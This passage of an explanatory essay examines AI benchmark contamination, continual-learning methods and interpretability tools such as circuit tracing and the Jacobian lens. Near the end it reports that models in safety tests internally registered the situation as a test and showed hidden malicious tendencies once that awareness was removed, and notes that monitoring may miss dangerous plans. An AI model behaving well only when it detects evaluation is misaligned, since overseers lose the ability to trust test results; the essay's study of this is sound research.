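All of this assumes that the scores measure ability. The problems found in SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of programming, are a reason for some caution. Models must fix real faults in open-source software, and each project's own tests determine whether a fix passes. The best models scored nearly 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the test. In the audit behind this decision, described by Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected fixes that worked. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory, which is a sign of contamination, the presence of test material in the training data.

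Landgrebe and Smith use both defects to discount high scores, but while contamination inflates a model's score, a test that rejects correct work lowers it. If no model could honestly pass the benchmark's 82 flawed problems, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. A score of 95% would then be suspicious, but a rise from 20% to 70% could still be mostly real.

SWE-bench Pro includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith find the contrast striking, though they acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder. To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers would have to compare equally difficult problems published before and after a model's training.

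Other tests have similar weaknesses. In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers removed wrong options from multiple-choice questions, and commercial models could guess the missing options, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all circumstances.

Companies can also select which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some companies privately entered many variants of a model and published only the best result. If ten variants are equally good but chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

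### Problems that no model could have memorised

Hidden tests avoid much of this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a plan to build hundreds of environments for *ARC-AGI-3* that no one had seen before, and the scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from games outside the public set. With OpenAI's memory system and maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

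Unsolved problems are an even stricter test of whether a model is repeating memorised answers, because it can't copy a proof that nobody has written. It can still combine known techniques, as mathematicians do. OpenAI reports that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on fresh, withheld material, but Astra's result contradicts this for puzzle games. They could reply that the games are much simpler than human life. ARC Prize agrees that its environments, unlike most real situations, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Keeping the test games hidden rules out memorised solutions, but developers can still train a model on similar games. Astra also needed little experience of each game, but it had already been trained on far more text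 than any person could read.

### Work without an automatic check

The results are weaker where people have to judge the work. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

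OpenAI's measurements of its own research support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By this measure, the tasks that agents complete half the time are a few hours long at most, less than a tenth of the working week reportedly measured with METR's new tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

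Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what models can do at work. OpenAI's figures support him on models' current abilities, but the trend is less discouraging, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

One possible explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each attempt, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can then give a model enormous amounts of practice. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. If this holds models back, a larger network trained in the same way may keep the same weakness, and progress would depend on finding a better training signal. Alternatively, skill at checkable tasks may carry over to other work after a delay. The scaling claim depends on something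 like the second possibility, and the evidence so far is compatible with both.

### What forecasts reveal about scaling

Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive are a poor guide to whether researchers believe in scaling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, discusses a large survey of AI experts. The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Differences in wording can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years. More importantly, someone who answers 2047 may expect either larger versions of today's models or a design that nobody has invented yet.

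Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions. Thezvi takes METR's report on Anthropic as a sign that AI systems could be improving themselves without human help in 2027, while Naam thinks that data from real work already contradict such forecasts. They disagree about how fast AI will progress, and either could be right even if progress continues to depend on new methods.

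## Whether networks can learn and be extended incrementally

OpenAI's memory system raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score without changing the model's weights. Critics who say neural networks are not incremental are usually talking about the weights, whether they mean learning over time or replacing parts.

### Forgetting in a network with two weights

Even a network with two inputs, two weights and one output can forget. Its output is the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the network is first trained to output 1 for the inputs (1, 1). The inputs are equal, so gradient descent raises both weights equally until each is 0.5. The network is then trained to output 0 for the inputs (1, 0). The second input is 0, so only the first weight changes. It falls to 0, which reduces the output for (1, 1) from 1 to 0.5.

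| Stage | Weights | Answer to (1, 1), should be 1 | Answer to (1, 0), should be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After then training on (1, 0) | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on both together | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weights (0, 1) satisfy both examples, so the network has room for both. It fails because it learns one after the other.

Under the same training rule as in the horse-and-fish network, each step on the second example changes the answer to the first by the learning rate times the error times the overlap between the two examples. The overlap here is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If the examples had no active inputs in common, the overlap would be 0 and learning the second would not change the answer to the first. But overlap also lets a network apply what it learns to similar cases, so removing all of it would prevent generalisation as well as forgetting.

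Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989. Experiments that year showed that training a network on one task after another could overwrite earlier knowledge held in shared weights, according to a short history in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen.

Whether larger networks forget less is disputed. Shenfeld and colleagues cite work by Ramasesh and others as evidence that larger models and more pre-training data reduce forgetting, but they still consider forgetting a persistent obstacle. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. One reason to expect size to help is that two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so widening a layer from 100 units to 10,000 cuts accidental overlap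 from about 10% to 1%. Extra width helps less with examples that are actually similar, such as last year's tax rules and this year's.

### How a network can stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. This can happen when backpropagation stops changing the weights of hidden units. Suppose a hidden unit replaces negative sums with zero, and earlier training has left it with weights that make its sum negative for every input. Its outgoing weights change in proportion to its activation, which is now always 0, so they stop changing. Its incoming weights also stop changing, because a small adjustment to them would leave the activation at 0. The unit stays off unless changes in earlier layers happen to revive it.

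One remedy is to find such units during training, give them new random incoming weights, and set their outgoing weights to 0. The network's outputs stay the same at first because the unit's activation is multiplied by 0. But the unit is active again, so its outgoing weights can change, and once they are no longer 0, its incoming weights can change too. Resetting a unit that is always off loses nothing, but resetting one that is rarely active might erase a skill the network seldom uses. Resetting units more freely therefore increases plasticity but risks more forgetting.

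This problem would matter much more for a network that had to keep learning for years than it does for a model that developers train in a few long stages and then freeze.

### The brain's fast and slow memory

People also forget, but usually gradually. The standard explanation is that the brain has two memory systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little. The neocortex learns slowly and extracts general rules from many experiences. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hippocampus passes recent memories to the neocortex during deep sleep, in a more abstract form than the original.

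The two-weight network shows why this division could work. Low overlap keeps memories in the hippocampus from interfering with one another. The neocortex needs overlap to generalise, but it can avoid sudden forgetting if it learns new memories a little at a time, mixed with older ones.

Simulations give some support to the idea that sleep helps prevent forgetting. In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, González, Sokolov and colleagues built a model of the thalamus and cortex in which learning a new memory damaged older ones, then tested whether simulated sleep protected them. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, described in UC San Diego's *Sleep derived how artificial neural networks can avoid catastrophic forgetting* (2022), an artificial network had sleep-like phases in which it received noisy input and changed its weights by a local rule, without being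 given correct answers. Without retraining, it recovered old tasks it had forgotten, so some trace of them must have survived in the weights.

Current language models have a kind of fast memory in their context window, the text they can draw on at one time. But the information there never moves into the weights, and it is lost when the session ends. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

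### Replay, protected weights and added capacity

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Suppose the two-weight network, now at (0, 0.5), trains on each example in turn until it gets that one right. After the next three rounds, its answers to (1, 1) are 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.94, with the error halving each time. Replay works well, but the developer has to keep the old data and use more computation to train on it again. In a related method, distillation, the new network learns to reproduce the old network's answers. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) notes that distillation generally still requires some stored data from each task.

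Another remedy is to protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), published in 2017, adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

total error = new task's error + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)².

Here *w*ᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the old task, *w*ᵢ is its current value, and λ sets the strength of the protection. *F*ᵢ estimates how sensitive the old answers are to weight *i*. The sum runs over all the weights, and changing an important weight adds more to it than changing an unimportant one by the same amount.

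In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to the first example, so each *F* is 1. If λ is also 1 and the new task's error is half the squared difference from the target, training on the second example ends at (0.25, 0.5). The network then outputs 0.75 for the first example and 0.25 for the second. It has forgotten half as much as before but also learned only half of the new task. Changing λ shifts the balance between remembering and learning, but training never reaches (0, 1), because the penalty treats each weight separately and doesn't reflect that raising the second would make up for lowering the first.

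A penalty that covered every pair of weights would solve this. For the first example, the penalty would be (λ/2) × (change in first weight + change in second weight)², which is zero whenever the two changes cancel, and training would end at (0, 1). But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of weights and would exceed 10²² for GPT-3, so practical methods have to approximate.

A developer can also freeze the old weights and add capacity for the new task. If the two-weight network keeps its weights of 0.5 and gains a hidden unit that switches on only for (1, 0), an outgoing weight of −0.5 corrects the second answer without affecting the first. But the network grows with every task, and the new unit has to switch on only for the inputs that need it.

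Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular method of this kind for language models. It trains two thin tables of numbers and adds their product to a frozen table of weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two tables measuring 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 contain about 131,000 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million weights. Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

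### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a language model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, answer science questions or use software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to copy supplied answers. They repeated the training with dozens of settings and measured forgetting by testing unrelated skills. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier skills, while the supervised ones lost much more, especially after learning mathematics.

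To find out why, the researchers trained a small network on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further on the digits only, and counted any even digit as a correct answer for a picture of an even number. Suppose the picture is a 4, and the network gives 70% of its probability to even digits, including 5% to the digit 0. Reinforcement learning can succeed by moving the other 30% onto the even digits that already have high probability. Supervised training might instead use 0 as the target answer, which also counts as correct but requires a much larger change.

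Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change with the KL divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new probabilities. A curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. They also worked out which correct labels would require the smallest change in the small network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which supervised training can also do with suitable examples.

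This explanation also suggests where reinforcement learning won't help. Each example in the two-weight network has only one right answer, so reinforcement learning has no gentler alternative to choose. It also can't reward a good answer unless the model occasionally produces one, and a model that has never read about an earthquake is unlikely to guess which towns it damaged.

### Self-distillation

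*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach a language model new facts and skills from examples while keeping it close to its original behaviour. The method works because a language model can often do a task better when shown an example. On a test of tool use, a seven-billion-parameter model got 42% of requests right on its own and 100% when shown an expert's response to the same request.

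1. The model answers a question without the expert's response.
2. A second copy, which can see the response, assigns probabilities to each token of that answer.
3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's.

The model thus learns from its own better-informed predictions, which are closer to its usual behaviour than the expert's wording is. The researchers tested the method on articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. To answer the indirect questions in the table, the model had to use the new facts in ways the articles did not spell out, such as naming the countries that needed humanitarian aid that year.

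| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article supplied each time | 91% | 100% |

The researchers also trained one model on three skills in turn. With supervised fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill once training moved to the next, but with self-distillation it kept all three. This is direct evidence against the claim that a network cannot add new skills to its weights one after another, although three skills are far fewer than a person learns in a career.

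Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, and the model still loses some earlier abilities. The results also depend on how well the model learns from examples in its context. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points better with seven billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. Scale therefore seems to make this kind of learning easier, though the method didn't come from scale alone.

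### Nested Learning and the sleep framework

In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) treat a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. In the accompanying memory design, different blocks of the network update at different rates. One block might change its weights every 100 steps and another every 10,000, each time by the sum of the adjustments since its last update. The fast block picks up recent information, while the slow one keeps older knowledge for longer. But both blocks update at step 10,000, and Behrouz and colleagues warn that forgetting can occur when updates coincide.

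Their sleep framework, which Google announced in October 2026, is meant to save what a fast block has learned before new information overwrites it. During a sleep phase, the model activates some unused parameters in a slower block. The version without these parameters then teaches the enlarged version, so that recent knowledge moves into the new parameters while the old ones remain stable. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model generates its own training material, and reinforcement learning favours material that improves its performance.

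Behrouz and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about passages after the text was no longer in its input. They compared their method with SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also generates its own training data.

| Method | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
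| Sleep framework, four memory speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep framework without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from dreaming. The framework led SEAL by only two or three points, and the version with 200 passages had 974 questions, so chance could account for part of the lead. The best model got more than half the questions wrong.

The multi-speed memory made a clearer difference in a translation test, in which models learned two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. An ordinary model translated much worse when it learned the languages one after the other than when it learned each separately. A model with three consolidation stages did almost as well learning them in sequence as separately. The results are promising, but the models in the framework's mathematics tests had at most eight billion parameters,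 and nobody has yet shown that the framework works at the size of a frontier model over months of use.

### Whether notes and long context are enough

Many agents, like the banking agent that wrote rules for itself, avoid forgetting by storing experience as text. An early example, *CLIN* (2023), improved over repeated attempts at simulated science tasks by updating a written memory.

To measure such learning, researchers have to separate it from the ability the model already had. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They calculate

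gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. Halfway through the task, the names and formats change.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in its context. When the same model kept notes instead, it gained 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate memory system tested with GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% at about twice the cost of the best system. Agents often kept mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. The benchmark did not test any method that changes weights, so it doesn't show whether those methods would do better.

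The benefit of experience can also depend on how much time an agent has. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that remembered earlier problems led those that started afresh by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead was only 1.2 points and three of the five agents with memory were no longer ahead, so experience helped agents reach good solutions sooner but rarely improved their final results.

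How much memory helps also depends on how closely tasks are related. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) designed some series of tasks so that solutions to early tasks were useful in later ones. Memory designs performed differently on these series, but ordinary series mostly didn't show those differences. When tasks had less in common, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) compared ten combinations of agent software and memory on ten models, and found that an added memory system did not reliably beat the one built into the agent.

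*Continual Learning Exam* gives agents 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. The best system cleared 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of tasks. These two figures alone can't show how much the system learned, because an agent that learned nothing between levels but had a 76% chance of passing each one would clear about 47% of levels and finish about 25% of tasks. Asawa and colleagues' comparison with a fresh start is better evidence that learning from text is still weak.

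Text can replace weight changes for some purposes. People can read, correct and delete notes, and the model's weights stay as they were when it was tested. In the test on natural disasters, a model given the right article did slightly better than one that had learned the facts through self-distillation, but a working agent would have to find the article itself. Context windows are also limited. A window of two million tokens holds about 1.5 million words, which a child who hears 20,000 words a day would hear in 75 days.

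Some new designs fall between notes and ordinary training. Titans, a Google design described in *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), updates a memory inside the network while it runs. According to Transformer, this memory is a small module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. An NVIDIA page describes another method, TTT-E2E, as the first to show promise in handling ever longer contexts. That is its developers' own assessment, and their models had three billion parameters.

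### Changing one fact or one part

Boiten's criticism is about changing parts of a system, and the smallest such change is to edit a single fact. Suppose a layer turns a list of numbers for a subject, such as a company, into a list for one of its attributes, such as the name of its director. An editor can calculate the smallest change to the weights that makes the layer output a new director for the company. But this change also affects every other subject whose list overlaps with the company's, for the same reason that learning (1, 0) damaged the answer to (1, 1).

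The damage grows with the number of edits. If the subjects are unrelated and the layer has 4,096 inputs, one edit typically disturbs another fact by about 1/√4,096, or 1.6% of the size of the edit. Random disturbances grow with the square root of their number, so the total reaches about 10% of the size of one edit after 41 edits and 100% after 4,096. Real subjects often resemble one another, and this increases the damage. An editor can choose changes that leave selected facts alone, but the layer has only 4,096 independent directions in which to make them.

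An edit may also change too little. If a company has a new director, the model's answer about who signs its accounts may also have to change. Self-distillation did well on such indirect questions, but it retrains the model instead of making one local edit.

Merging separately trained networks also combines what they have learned. Simple averaging fails in the two-weight case. Starting from (0, 0), one copy learns the first example and ends at (0.5, 0.5). The other already gives the right answer to the second example, so it stays at (0, 0). Their average, (0.25, 0.25), gives 0.5 on the first example and 0.25 on the second, both wrong. Merging is easier when the weight changes overlap little or agree. *Agent-Dice* (2026) combines weight changes more selectively, with a method designed to amplify what they have in common, and reports good results for agents that use tools or graphical interfaces.

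Separate modules come closest to what a software engineer would want. Several teams could each train a LoRA adapter for the same frozen model, and removing an adapter would restore the original model exactly. But an adapter is trained to adjust one model's weights, so it generally won't work with a new base model. Two adapters that work well separately may interfere when both are active, so engineers have to test the combination. If only one is active at a time, the system needs a way to choose the right one for each input. Adapters partly answer Boiten's criticism because developers can add and remove whole modules, but they don't help developers find and replace the faulty part of the base model, which holds most of the knowledge.

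### The dispute over continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, according to Transformer. He argued that language models can't become generally intelligent without it and that researchers would not solve it within the next few years. Sutskever agreed in an interview later that year. But in August 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

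They may be arguing partly about different things. Patel and Sutskever are right that frozen models lack an important human ability. But progress may not need a fundamentally new kind of network, since self-distillation let an ordinary transformer learn three skills one after another. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert goes further, arguing that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, but the benchmarks so far don't support him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest argument that language models could transform the world even without continual learning, which might be true whether or not those models are generally intelligent.

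As of November 2026, the public record did not show that Douglas's prediction had come true. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October, still described deployed language models as "largely static". The agents tested in *Continual Learning Exam* that month and by Qin and colleagues in November all had frozen weights. Douglas did not define "satisfying", and someone who counts notes and long context as learning could argue that he was partly right, because experience did make agents faster. But agents in Asawa and colleagues' tests missed most of the possible improvement, and the methods that change weights had succeeded mainly in small models over short sequences of tasks.

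## Whether networks can be analysed

Developers can't replace a faulty part of a network until they know which part is at fault. Among critics who call neural networks opaque, Yudkowsky concludes that people who don't understand intelligence should not expect to build it, while Boiten concludes that nobody should rely on a system that its developers can't specify, test or repair part by part.

### Yudkowsky: building without understanding

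Yudkowsky's essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, in the debate collection Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008), opens with a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replies that this ignorance is a fact about the man, not the network, so it can't be what makes the network work.

He then listed five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a computer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. The others were to wait for the internet to become complex enough, enter a huge number of common-sense facts, copy a brain part by part, and rerun evolution. He accepted that the last two would eventually work, although rerunning evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon, but he did not say the same of large neural networks.

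But evolution works without understanding, so his concession means that understanding is not strictly necessary. His remaining claim is that a builder without insight has no good reason to expect success with feasible resources. That was fair in 2008. Scaling experiments have since given builders a reason that does not depend on insight, because a measured trend in loss supports a forecast even when nobody can explain the trend.

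Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and mastering them means mastering the details. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. Language models fit Hanson's view in one way, since they absorb an enormous amount of detail from text. But Hanson did not foresee them either. The day before his reply, he had called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

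Yudkowsky's second reason for wanting to understand AI was that, even if an opaque method worked, its builder could not predict that the result would be benign. The success of language models does not answer this objection, which is about what a capable system will do, not whether anyone can build one.

### Boiten: no parts to test

Boiten argues that neural networks not only lack separate parts but also have no useful level of description between the overall task and the individual weights, so engineers can't refine a rough design in steps as they usually do. Developers can test only the whole system, and it has far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens.

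Testers of ordinary software also measure coverage, such as the share of a program's instructions that their tests have run. Boiten says this has no meaningful equivalent in a network, because the whole system takes part in every computation. Testing a single prompt would count as complete coverage but show almost nothing about how the network would respond to the next one.

Random sampling gives more assurance than Boiten allows. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 cases at random from real use and the system handles them all correctly. A system that failed once in a thousand cases would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time, so the failure rate is probably lower. But the estimate no longer applies if people start using the system differently or search for inputs that make it fail. To support a failure rate of one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion cases without a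 failure.

Developers can repeat old tests after changing a neural network, although Boiten also says that this practice, called regression testing, is impossible. However, they lack a reason to believe that the change didn't affect the network's behaviour on untested inputs. In ordinary software, they have that reason because they know which module changed and what depends on it.

He concludes that responsible professionals should not use current AI for any serious application. He also expects exponentially more data and effort to make the output more plausible but not fundamentally more reliable, and he attributes this limit to the nature of the systems rather than a temporary lack of tools. His argument would be weaker if researchers could find meaningful parts inside a large network.

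### Why one unit can have several meanings

Recording when each unit is active is the obvious way to look for a network's parts, but it often fails because a network can store more features than it has units. This arrangement is called superposition. A feature is anything the network represents, such as whether a text is in French.

Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees from the others:

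- A is (1, 0);
- B is (−0.5, 0.87);
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

When several features are active, their directions add up. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies each of the layer's two activations by the corresponding number for that feature and adds the results.

| Active features | Readout for A | Readout for B | Readout for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
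| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A is active, a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero recovers it perfectly. If A and B are both active, the same rule recovers only those two, each at half strength. If all three features are active, they cancel out and the later units receive nothing.

This arrangement works well for rare features because they are seldom active together, so a network gains a lot from packing them together and loses little. If three features are each active 1% of the time, independently of one another, two or more are active together on only about 1% of the occasions when any is active. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%.

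This packing makes the network harder to interpret. An activation of −0.5 in the first unit could mean B or C, and neither unit stands for a single feature. An analyst also has to discover the three directions, which aren't recorded anywhere. In a layer with thousands of units, features can overlap much less, but there may be far more features to find.

### Splitting activity into features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for these directions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder takes the activity of one layer of a language model, turns it into activations for a large number of candidate features, and rebuilds the original activity from them. Training typically minimises

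reconstruction error + penalty × total activity of the features.

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to represent each input with few features. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would have three hidden units that correspond to A, B and C. Researchers then have to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most.

The penalty can also produce misleading features. When A and B are both fully active, representing them separately takes 2 units of activity. Their sum, (0.5, 0.87), has a length of 1, so a single feature for "A and B" needs only 1 unit. If red things in some text are usually cars, the autoencoder may learn "red car" instead of "red" and "car". Which features it learns depends partly on how many the researchers allow and how heavily they penalise activity, so the features are only candidates until an experiment shows that the model uses them.

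One such experiment is to amplify a feature and see how the model's output changes. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of its model called Golden Gate Claude, which then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but a list of features does not explain how the model gets from one feature to another.

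### Tracing a circuit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed to follow those steps. The researchers train a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers between a transformer's attention layers. At each of these layers, it converts the input into sparse features and uses them to predict the output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then replace the original layers with it and graph which features influenced which others on a particular prompt. The paper applies the method to an 18-layer language model.

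The imitation is imperfect, so errors would build up from layer to layer if uncorrected. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, another company's attempt to repeat the work, describes one remedy. Suppose a layer's true output is 0.80 and the transcoder predicts 0.74. The analyst adds the missing 0.06 for that prompt, so the later layers receive exactly what they would have in the original model. This keeps the rest of the trace accurate, but the 0.06 remains unexplained.

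Anthropic's researchers then applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights a trace of the same prompt in three languages. The model used similar circuits for all three, so it had apparently learned something more general than a separate set of word associations for each language.

The researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen those prompts themselves, so the estimate doesn't mean that the method explains a quarter of everything the model does. They also said that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it shows may come from the replacement model rather than the original.

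A trace made on one prompt can also fail to apply to another. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on a well-studied task, in which a model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". The researchers traced a separate circuit for every prompt that three language models answered correctly. They found no single circuit for the task. The circuits varied systematically with the structure of the prompt and fell into a small number of groups. An engineer could perhaps catalogue a few variants of each mechanism, but would first have to know that the variants exist.

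### Reading words the model has not produced

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied larger Claude models with the Jacobian lens, a tool that takes less computation because it needs no separate network. For each layer, they measured how a small change in activity affects the model's final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word "spider" at some point.

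The lens can show steps that never appear in the output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it shows 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers.

The researchers test whether the model uses these steps by swapping them. If the activity has a value of 0.9 for "spider" and 0.1 for "ant", they exchange the two numbers and change nothing else, and the model's answer changes from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

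Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animal with swapping the answer directly, because the spider direction might contain some of the answer 8. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

They also used a different method to build representations of the intermediate steps, and split each one into the part that the lens directions could describe and the rest. The table shows what happened when they swapped each part on 90 questions.

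| What the researchers swapped | Share of the representation's variance | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The part the lens describes | roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| The rest | roughly 85–90% | 28% |
| The rest, with the lens part held fixed | roughly 85–90% | 6% |

A small part of the activity therefore accounted for most of the effect on reasoning, and other abilities barely depended on it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

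Bai and colleagues studied a toy network that does multiplication, but Gurnee and colleagues found meaningful internal structure in commercial models. Boiten denies that current systems have such structure. The structure they found still falls well short of a software module, which has a known interface. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will use the part of the activity that the lens describes, and the swap failed on at least 30% of their questions.

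In some safety tests, the lens also revealed words such as "fake" and "fictional" inside the model, a sign that it had registered the situation as a test, which ordinary testing would miss. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed previously hidden malicious tendencies. This supports Boiten's distrust of testing, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects one. But the lens also gives developers something to check besides the output.

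Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the lens. It can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts are related, so a readout might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without connecting them. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers do not claim that monitoring with the lens is enough to catch a dangerous plan, because a well-practised habit might bypass this part of the network, as fluent Spanish did.

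People outside Anthropic can check the method on other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. But most of the experiments use models whose weights only Anthropic has.

### Whether larger networks are harder to analyse

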